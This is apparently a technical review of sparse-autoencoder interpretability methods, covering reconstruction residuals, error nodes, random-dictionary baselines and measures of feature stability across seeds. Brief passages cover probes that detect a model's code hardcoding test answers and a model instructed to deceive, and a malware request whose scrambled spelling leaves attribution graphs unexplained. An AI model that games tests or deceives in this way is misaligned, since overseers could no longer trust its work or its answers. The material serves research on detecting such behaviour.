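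In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a linear classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The probe detected code from Qwen3-8B that hardcoded the answers to visible tests. Its average score on the full activations was 3.84, of which the reconstruction supplied 1.00 and the residual 2.84, or 74%. They then ablated the 50 features that a learned mask had ranked highest for reproducing the score. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on full activations. Because the probe is linear, the ablation lowered its score by the same amount in both cases, but the residual usually kept the full score on the same side of the decision boundary. A test on reconstructions alone would have suggested that the probe depended heavily on these features.

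Results obtained by discarding the residual describe the model with the SAE spliced in, and they apply to the original model only to the extent that the two behave alike. But a coverage claim, that a set of features accounts for a behaviour, requires this kind of test, because a residual left in place may be causing the effect that the researcher attributes to the features. For their faithfulness score, Marks and colleagues therefore fix every residual outside the circuit at its average value.

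Neither method alone is enough to support a claim about mechanism, because the edit may act through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### When the residual is longer than the edit

The main experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* has a more worrying ratio of residual to ablation. Tiwari and colleagues tested which features linked to a truth probe also drove Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers when it was instructed to deceive and answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. Their SAE had an NMSE of 0.21. Since NMSE compares squared lengths, the residual's typical length was √0.21, or about 46% of the activation's. The main ablation removed 16 features and, on average, 5.7% of the activation's length.

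The residual was therefore about eight times as long as the edit, and its squared length was about 65 times as large. The paper's ablation formula subtracts the features from the true activation, so the residual is the same before and after the edit and can't account for the difference between the two answers. If Tiwari and colleagues had instead decoded an edited code and compared the result with the untouched model, nearly all the change in the activation would have come from losing the residual.

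The ablations also show that the size of the removed part is a poor predictor of the effect. The 16 features that aligned best with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice the share of the features in the main ablation, but removing them flipped only about half as many answers.

The reconstruction error still limits what we can conclude from the study about completeness. Tiwari and colleagues cite the NMSE and a reconstruction cosine of 0.89 as evidence that their edits act in a basis that captures most of the activation. The cosine adds little, since 1 − 0.89² is 0.21, the same as the NMSE. Both measure how well the whole activation is reconstructed, while the study is about one direction in it. Splitting the truth probe's score between the reconstruction and the residual, as the paper does for the Qwen probe, would test that direction.

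### What residuals contain

If an SAE's reconstruction error were random noise, replacing an activation with its reconstruction would harm the model's predictions about as much as adding a random vector of the same length as the error. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Wes Gurnee made this comparison in 2024 and found that the SAE errors raised the loss more. The gap disappeared in follow-up work the same year, which instead compared the errors with a perturbation in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

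A plausible explanation is that a random vector spreads its length over many directions that have little effect on the later layers. The difference between two real activations lies along directions in which real inputs vary, which the later layers have learned to respond to. If so, SAE errors resemble a change in the text more than noise, and they are not unusually harmful for their size.

The same paper measured how systematic the errors are. It fitted a linear map from activations to residuals for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored it on about 97,000 held-out activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE. A second linear fit predicted the residual's squared length and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The activation fully determines the residual because an SAE is a fixed function, but a linear formula need not recover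 this much of it. One possible cause is a group of directions that the SAE mostly fails to learn. Shrinkage is not the whole explanation, because a residual that came only from codes being too small would have a cosine near 1 with the activation, and the predicted residuals had a cosine of about 0.5.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed L0, wider SAEs had less linearly predictable error, while the rest of the error stayed roughly constant. Wider SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, so training a bigger SAE may help little if a researcher's prompts contain those tokens.

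Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, which is compatible with the first-order account. Size can predict the average increase in loss over many tokens but still poorly predict the effect on one behaviour on one set of prompts.

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) split the residual by direction instead, and their result shows a limit of the first-order account. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that a gradient-based score ranked as most important to the prediction. With 64 active features, its normalised error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary TopK SAE. But splicing its reconstruction into the model lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while the TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The method uses the correct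 next token to choose the layer, but the loss still fell by about 0.21 when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead.

They then divided the residual into a part parallel to the gradient of the prediction and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back separately:

| Activation passed to the later layers | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction + parallel part | 3.667 |
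| Reconstruction + perpendicular part | 4.108 |

The part of the residual perpendicular to the gradient changed the loss by 0.330, three times as much as the parallel part did, even though its product with the gradient is zero and so it should have no first-order effect. The likely reason is that the residual is too long for the gradient at the starting point to describe how the loss changes. A normalised error of 0.24 means the residual is about half as long as the activation, and almost all of that length is perpendicular to the gradient (the average absolute cosine between residual and gradient was 0.0103). The product g·r takes little compute and can flag a dangerous residual, but a value near zero doesn't show that a large residual is harmless. That can be tested by splicing in the reconstruction and measuring the behaviour.

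Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower loss to discarding activity that interferes with prediction. But their SAE also moved the predictions further from the original model's, which is a reason for caution in a causal study of that model. By their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and spliced predictions was 495, compared with 109 for the TopK SAE. When they fine-tuned the decoder to match the original predictions more closely, the divergence fell to 98, but the change in loss from splicing rose to +0.07, so splicing no longer lowered the loss.

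### Error nodes

The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues often depend on error nodes, which represent the residuals.

A preliminary study, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, examined error nodes in Gemma-2 2B on a task that requires choosing the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where "go" is correct. Ablating the error nodes of SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, which is unrelated to an SAE's residual) destroyed the circuit's performance. Ablating the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did much less damage. Restoring a narrow group of later features to their original values repaired all of the damage.

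In this circuit, the error nodes seem to hold an intermediate step. The strongest one, at layer 17, feeds directly into a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, and the error nodes matter much less after that. The study's hypothesis is that the model builds up the concept across several layers, so no single-layer SAE can represent it until it is nearly complete. A researcher who ablated the "plural subject" feature might correctly conclude that the verb depends on it but be unable to trace where the feature gets its information.

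In this study, the first-order estimate for the error nodes on the residual stream correlated almost perfectly with the measured effect of replacing each node's value with its value from a contrasting sentence. This replacement presumably changes the activation less than removing a whole residual does, which would explain why the estimate agreed better with the measured effect here than in ScopeSAE.

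The study also found that a circuit's faithfulness score can become extreme on prompts where the score's denominator is close to zero. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.833 across all prompts, but 0.526 on the roughly one-third of prompts where the model strongly preferred the correct verb.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured the share of influence that error nodes carry in Anthropic's attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs use transcoders, a relative of SAEs that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer's output, while features in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to the outputs of later layers. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so an explanation traced backwards has to stop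 when it reaches one.

The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

| Transcoders with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
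| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but error nodes interrupt 63% of the influence for the per-layer transcoders and 39% in the other case. Path length accounts for most of the difference. If about 80% of the input is explained at each step, the explained share after 2.3 steps is roughly 0.80^2.3, or 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, with 78% explained at each of 3.7 steps, it is roughly 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. Because errors compound at each step, an error that seems tolerable at one layer can leave most of a long causal chain unexplained.

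These figures are averages over ordinary text, and the error can be much larger on unusual prompts. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words in the attribution graph is an error node, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features. A researcher studying refusals may care most about prompts like this one.

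The graphs reproduce the model's output exactly on the prompt they were built for only because Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back at each layer. These errors stay fixed when a researcher changes a feature, although in the real model the change would alter later activations and therefore later errors. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching perturbations in both the graphs' model and the real one, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew over further layers.

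### The residual as an unmeasured common cause

A researcher can also estimate the effect of one feature on another without intervening. The method is to run the model on many texts, record the code A of a feature at a middle layer and the code B of a feature at a later layer, and fit a regression of B on A. The residual then causes a different problem, because it may influence both codes. Suppose that u is the activity along some direction of an earlier layer's residual, and that the true relationship is

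B = βA + γu + noise

where the noise is unrelated to A and u. If the regression leaves out u, its slope approaches

β + γ · Cov(A, u) / Var(A)

This is the omitted-variable formula. The second term is the bias, and it is zero only if u has no direct effect on B or is uncorrelated with A.

Let A and u each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, with β = 0.2 and γ = 1. The slope approaches 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, four times the true effect. With γ = −1 it approaches −0.4, which has the wrong sign. Collecting more text makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The reconstruction gate is unlikely to catch this problem, because u might account for just 1% of the variance at its layer. An SAE that missed u but reconstructed everything else perfectly would then have an FVU of only 0.01.

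Ablating the first feature while keeping the residual avoids this bias. The edit changes A but not u, so B changes by 0.2 for each unit of A.

If the decoder can adjust freely to minimise squared error, training leaves the residual at A's own layer uncorrelated with every code over the training data, because any remaining correlation would let the decoder reduce the error further. This partly protects causal results from the residual at that layer, but not from residuals at other layers. The protection can also fail when training restricts the decoder or when the researcher's prompts differ from the training text.

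The regression omits the residual, but a researcher can measure it by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation, then add it to the regression. The residual has as many coordinates as the activation, often thousands, so estimating a coefficient for each takes a lot of text. Keeping only the principal components with the most variance would take less text, but it could leave out the direction that biases the estimate, since that direction may have very little variance.

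## Low reconstruction error with the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with directions that match none of the model's concepts. Suppose a model represents one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), and the two usually occur together, with a typical activation of (4, 3). An SAE with the correct directions needs two features, with codes of 4 and 3. An SAE with the single direction (0.8, 0.6) produces the same reconstruction from one feature with a code of 5. Training favours the second SAE because it has the same error and a lower L0. But ablating its feature removes both concepts, and a researcher who had labelled the feature after the first concept would attribute the effects of both to that concept.

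Joshi and colleagues warned that more than one dictionary can reach a good training loss. Korznikov and colleagues add that sparse dictionary learning is computationally intractable in general and may not have a unique solution unless the data meet fairly strong conditions. To measure how often training picks the wrong directions, researchers need data whose true features they already know.

### Recovery on synthetic data

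Korznikov and colleagues built such data by drawing 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each synthetic activation is the sum of the active features, about 20 on average, with strengths close to 1. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. They scored recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the nearest decoder direction.

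In the easier version, all features fire equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because TopK fixes the number of active features per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions during training.

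In the more realistic version, firing rates range from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, so a threshold on explained variance could not have distinguished them, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

The recovered features were almost all frequent ones, because rare features contribute little to the error. With these firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE could miss the other 57% and lose almost no explained variance. This matters for a causal study of a rare behaviour, since the features behind it may be among those that barely affect the score.

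The test is harsh in that 20 of 3,200 features are active at once in only 100 dimensions, which causes severe interference. Even if each encoder row equalled a true direction, dozens of absent features would score as high as a typical present one. This may be why finding more of the true directions didn't raise TopK's explained variance. The features also fire independently, unlike those in a real network.

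Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and form hierarchies. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest learned direction.

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
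| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Explained variance works better here for ranking SAEs. At each sparsity level, ranking by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking by recovery. But a fixed cut-off would still be misleading, because two SAEs with an explained variance of about 0.89 have recoveries of 0.644 and 0.489.

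Recovery also seems to depend on how researchers train and score the SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 SAEs across five architectures on the same benchmark, and almost all had an average matched cosine between 0.56 and 0.79. The two averages may cover different sets of true features, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Lower error, fewer true features

A smaller experiment by Bal produced the opposite ranking, in which the SAEs with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. The activations came from a toy network that compresses 32 input properties into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the properties and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on these activations and counted a property as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. These are the averages over three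 seeds for TopK:

| Active features (k) | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |

The SAE with k = 13 had about 1/34 the reconstruction error of the SAE with k = 4, but recovered about 1/9 as many properties. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty showed the same pattern.

The likely reason is that 13 active features are more than enough to reach any point in eight dimensions. Almost any dictionary can then reconstruct the data well, so the error no longer pushes the learned directions towards the true ones. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 removes the reversal. At an L0 of about 4, TopK had a lower loss than the L1 SAE (0.0106 vs 0.0143) and higher recovery (1.00 vs 0.77). On *SynthSAEBench*, raising k from 20 to 100 improved both scores for every architecture, so a higher L0 doesn't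 always harm recovery.

Bal's contrast also shrank when he retrained the two extreme SAEs with settings that make every run numerically identical. The SAE with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 properties, up from an average of between two and three. The SAE with k = 4 again recovered all 22, though two of its matching features never fired when their property was present. Bal attributes the change to the new pipeline converging on different weights. But recovery had varied by only about 0.06 across the original three seeds, so a jump this large suggests something else may have changed too. The rerun used one seed, and the experiment is better treated as an example of a possible failure than as an estimate of how often it happens.

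### Frozen baselines on real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test there. They prevented part of the SAE from learning and checked whether its scores fell. They compared three such baselines with ordinary SAEs:

- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
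- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens of text. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

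| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single most informative feature classifies texts by properties such as sentiment or language. Guessing would score 0.50. The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark. For a sentence like "Paris is in France", a researcher trains a mask that determines which codes to copy from another token, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at keeping the others unchanged.

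Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability on 200 randomly chosen features per SAE. One copy of GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

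No single baseline matches the fully trained SAEs on every metric, although *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* summarises these results by saying that the baselines do match them. Its summary uses the soft-frozen decoder as the baseline for reconstruction and editing, but the frozen decoder for probing. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three seeds per group. The results better support the conclusion that an SAE can get respectable scores with directions that training barely determined, so a respectable score is weak evidence that the directions are right.

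The causal editing results need particular care because an edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5, failing completely on the target fact and succeeding completely on the others. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B had zero explained variance and a probing accuracy of 0.50, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Nearly all the editing scores for Llama-3-8B, and for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, lie between 0.48 and 0.54, so they provide little evidence about any of the SAEs, trained or frozen.

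The test is more informative at layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.720. The frozen decoder scored only slightly above the floor, while the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE. Edits at this layer therefore appear to work with directions that stay fairly close to random. This supports claims about edits made with such an SAE, but not claims about which concepts its individual features represent, because the mask can combine any number of features.

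The five-dataset probing metric is noisy. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, even when both runs use the same SAE. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder was 0.029, which is below that threshold. A newer version with 113 datasets can detect differences of about 0.004, so it would test this gap better.

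### Why random directions score well

A large random dictionary can reconstruct much of an activation just because it has so many directions. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space are nearly perpendicular, but among 73,728 random directions, the 160 closest to a given activation have an average cosine of about 0.066 with it.

Now add up those 160 directions, each of length one. Their parts along the activation all point the same way and total 160 × 0.066, or about 10.5. Their sideways parts point in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √160, or 12.6. The squared cosine between the sum and the activation is therefore

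10.5² / (10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.41

With the best scaling, this is also the share of the activation's squared length that the sum explains. The calculation involves no learning beyond that scaling, and it comes close to the 43% of variance that the frozen-decoder SAE explained when its directions were uniformly random. The 57% in the table is for directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. For Llama-3-8B, which has more dimensions and a larger dictionary, the same calculation gives 0.30, and the measured value was 0.27.

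On the synthetic data, the calculation gives an explained variance of a little over 0.6 for 3,200 random directions. The three architectures that failed to recover the features reached 0.67, only slightly better than chance. Explained variance means little unless it is compared with the value that a random dictionary of the same size and L0 would reach.

The soft-frozen decoder works differently, and calling its directions near-random undersells what they can learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as

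d = 0.8 s + 0.6 u

where s is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a partial one may be enough. If u points along a true feature, d has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, far more than chance would give. When many features fire together, their learned parts can reinforce each other while their random parts largely cancel.

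When the limit was tightened to a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part could be at most 0.31 long, but explained variance was still 0.691 and the causal editing score was 0.681. Ordinary SAEs also seem to make most of their progress through small movements. After 5% of training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's decoder directions were still close to where they started, but its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

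Probing and interpretability scores depend mainly on the encoder. The encoder can learn even when the decoder is frozen, so a feature can fire on a recognisable concept while adding a random direction to the reconstruction. Its label would be accurate, but ablating the feature would subtract something unrelated to the concept. When the encoder is frozen instead, the scores are partly due to chance, because some of its tens of thousands of random features will correlate with almost any concept.

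*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models. The random models had learned no concepts, so their SAEs' scores must come from the structure of the text, the architecture or the SAE itself.

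### Related comparisons

No direct replication on language models seems to have appeared, but two other studies included random dictionaries as controls. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE features to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials. It picked the best feature for each trial attribute on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.399 for SAE features and 0.221 for random directions. But a probe that predicted whether a trial would be completed was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate with the SAE, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Training seems to help most when one feature has to represent one concept, as a causal claim about a single feature requires.

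*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports that SAEs trained with frozen random decoders on two vision models left between 11% and 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5% to 11% for fully trained SAEs. A reconstruction check with a lenient threshold would accept them all. Checking L0 would have identified them, because it was two to five times as high as in the fully trained SAEs under the same sparsity penalty.

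Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen baselines on the same data and compare them on each metric, over several seeds if possible. Each SAE in their experiments took about 12 hours on one GPU. The same comparison would help before a causal study. If a frozen baseline produces the same effect as the trained feature, the effect doesn't depend on having learned the right direction.

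### Whether the stability gate would catch them

The stability gate should reject a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. If two such dictionaries are drawn independently at the size used for Gemma-2-2B, a direction in one will have a cosine of about 0.09 with its closest counterpart in the other. In the vision experiments, matches between trained features and features with random directions also had low decoder cosines, and none reproduced the trained feature's effect on the model.

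Random directions drawn from the covariance of real activations are less certain to fail the gate. If one direction dominates the variance, which massive activations can cause, most draws will point mostly along it, with either sign. With 97% of the variance in that direction, two independent draws would often have an absolute cosine above 0.9. The gate could then accept untrained directions unless the researcher had first removed the dominant component.

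Cross-seed stability is harder to predict for soft-frozen decoders. Two directions with perpendicular random starts could in principle reach a cosine of 0.96, since each may rotate by about 37 degrees towards the other. But each training run would then have to move its direction towards a random vector that exists only in the other run. If both runs move towards the same feature of the model, only the learned parts of their directions overlap, and the cosine is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It could rise to about 0.45 if both starts were unusually close to the feature. A threshold of 0.7 should therefore reject most of these features, but Korznikov and colleagues report no comparison across seeds, so this prediction is untested.

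The stability check works only if the second run uses a new random initialisation. Korznikov and colleagues gave all their variants the same initialisation, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But two frozen decoders with the same initialisation would match perfectly, and two soft-frozen ones would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 even if they moved in opposite directions. If a study changes only the order of the training data, features can therefore look stable just because both runs started from the same values. Initialisation can also inflate stability in SAEs that train normally. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from combinations of data points, partly to how they are initialised.

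## Measuring whether features recur across training seeds

To check stability, a researcher trains at least two SAEs with different random seeds and looks for the features of one in the others. Features come out of training in no particular order, so the researcher has to pair them up before scoring them. Studies pair and score features differently, and their headline figures include 30% of features shared and an average cosine similarity of 0.82.

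### Running the comparison

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train the SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, giving each a new random initialisation.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length one, so that the cosine of two directions is their dot product.
3. Compute the cosine of every feature in the first SAE with every feature in the second.
4. Choose a match for each feature.
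5. Compare the cosine of each match with a threshold, and with the cosine that chance would produce.

In the first step, the researcher can also change the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their results therefore cover only differences in initialisation. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably made their SAEs easier to match. Another laboratory is unlikely to use the same order, so a claim that others could find the same feature needs a test that varies both initialisation and data order.

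Comparing SAEs released by others carries the opposite risk. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why earlier work matched features so well between neighbouring layers.

The directions also have to be in the same coordinates. Gerasimov and colleagues standardise the activations before training, then fold that scaling back into the weights before normalising the decoder. Without this step, comparing SAEs with different preprocessing would be misleading.

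Some studies, including one by Song and colleagues, take the absolute value of the cosine, which counts two opposite directions as identical. This is questionable for a causal study because codes are never negative, so features with opposite directions push the activation in opposite ways.

### Choosing a match

The simplest method, best match, takes whichever feature in the second SAE has the highest cosine with the given feature. The alternative is one-to-one matching, which uses each feature in the second SAE only once. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, writes it as

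π* = argmax over π of Σₖ cos(dₖ, d′π(k))

where π is a way of assigning the features of one SAE to those of the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total.

The two methods differ when two features have the same closest match. Suppose the first SAE has split a concept into two features. Their cosines with one feature in the second SAE are 0.9 and 0.8, and their cosines with everything else are 0.1. Best match pairs both with that feature, so both pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs only the closer one with it, and the other fails because its match has a cosine of 0.1. Best match is better for a pass/fail check on individual features because it tests whether the second SAE contains a similar direction, regardless of how the other features are matched. One-to-one matching is a better test of whether two whole dictionaries agree.

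In practice the choice makes little difference to the results. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched features overlapped by 98%, and Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of features either way. The choice affects running time much more. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so going from 16,384 features to 65,536 multiplies it by 64.

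Most studies compare only decoder directions. An ablation also depends on the encoder, so Paulo and Belrose's criterion, which covers both, is a stricter test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that meet this criterion alongside two decoder-only scores, the average best cosine and the fraction of features above 0.7. Features with similar decoder directions can behave differently, so *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) takes the features with a decoder cosine above 0.7 and picks the one whose activity over time correlates best.

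### The 0.7 threshold

Paulo and Belrose chose the 0.7 threshold after plotting the cosines of matched features in two SAEs for Pythia-160M, which showed one cluster of close pairs and another of nearly unrelated ones. Features that had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder had an average cosine of 0.72, while those with different partners averaged 0.33. Gerasimov and colleagues took 0.7 from Leask and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues took it from them. None of these three studies relates the threshold to how similar the causal effects of matched features are.

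A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the matched direction d′ can be written as

d′ = 0.7 d + 0.71 u

where d is the original direction and u is some direction perpendicular to it. Slightly more than half of the match's squared length therefore lies outside the original direction. Matches at this level also don't chain together. If two features each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as −0.02.

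Song and colleagues found that matched features with higher cosines had more similar descriptions. They had a language model describe the two features in each pair separately, then rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. However, the top group covers too wide a range of cosines to show whether 0.7 is a better cut-off than 0.6 or 0.9.

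Raising the threshold lowers the number of matches. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on several kinds of SAE and found that the ranking of the SAEs stayed the same. A comparison between designs therefore doesn't depend much on the threshold, but the number of features that pass a stability check does.

### The chance level

Even two random dictionaries have some similar directions, because matching compares each feature with thousands of candidates and keeps the closest. The dot product of a single pair of random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For large d its distribution is close to normal, so the chance that it exceeds t standard deviations is very roughly e^(−t²/2).

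With n candidates, the expected number above that level is about n·e^(−t²/2). The best match lies near the point where this number falls to one, which gives t = √(2 ln n). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

chance level ≈ √(2 ln(n) / d)

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this is √(19.4 / 768), or 0.16. (The rough tail formula slightly overestimates this, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.14.) For 131,000 features in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, it is 0.08. In both cases, a cosine of 0.7 between random directions is practically impossible.

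The chance level matters more for average scores, especially in small networks. *PhysSAE* reports an average cosine of about 0.35 between SAEs and interprets this as a sign that the SAEs found different but equally valid decompositions. With 1,000 features in 128 dimensions, chance would give about 0.3, so 0.35 would mean almost no agreement. The same score in Llama 3 8B would be more than four times the chance level.

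The random dictionary must also be searched for matches in the same way as the real one. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* compares an average decoder cosine of 0.724 with a random baseline of 0.034. That baseline draws its candidates at random instead of by decoder similarity, so it is lower than the best match in a random dictionary would be.

Real decoder directions are not spread evenly over all dimensions, so the chance level is higher than the formula gives. If 16,384 directions effectively occupied only 50 dimensions, random best matches would have a cosine of about 0.5. Lim and colleagues tested one alternative by applying a random rotation to the second dictionary. This keeps the angles between its own features but destroys any correspondence with the first, and no feature then had a match above 0.7. The rotation also moves the dictionary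 away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most, so this test can't measure how much agreement comes merely from both SAEs using those directions.

As a more demanding control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features fell sharply. The stability gate can therefore detect a case that interpretability scores can miss, as noted earlier.

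Knowing the highest score a method could reach is also useful. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) groups features into clusters by decoder direction and tests whether other training runs produce similar clusters. Because clustering is partly random, the paper scales the result so that 1 means two runs agree as well as repeated clusterings of a single dictionary.

### Why a dictionary average can mislead

Song and colleagues summarise cross-seed stability with the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching:

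PW-MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′π(i))|

Here aᵢ and a′π(i) are matched decoder directions and n is the number of features. A value of 1 means the dictionaries are identical up to the order, sign and length of their directions.

Deciding which individual features pass a stability check requires each feature's match score, not just this average. The PW-MCC is 0.80 if every feature has a match at 0.80, but also if half the features have a match at 1.0 and the other half at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, all the features pass in the first case and only half pass in the second.

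An average of 0.80 guarantees very little about how many features pass. Let p be the share above the threshold. These features contribute at most 1 each and the rest at most 0.7, so

p + 0.7(1 − p) ≥ 0.80

and p must be at least one third. An average of 0.724 guarantees only 8%.

The cosine similarity between matched features varies widely in real SAEs. Song and colleagues grouped the features of a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M by how often they fired. Features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their matches, while those that fired more than 26,700 times averaged 0.96. Similarity also varied within the largest group, whose features fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, with an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

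### How many seeds are enough

The quantity that a researcher needs for a single feature is its *reappearance probability*, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as the chance that a newly trained SAE contains a match for it:

pᵢ = Pr( maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7 )

One can estimate the probability that a feature of one SAE, the anchor, recurs under a new seed by training N other SAEs with independent seeds and dividing the number that contain a match by N. The number of matching SAEs follows a binomial distribution.

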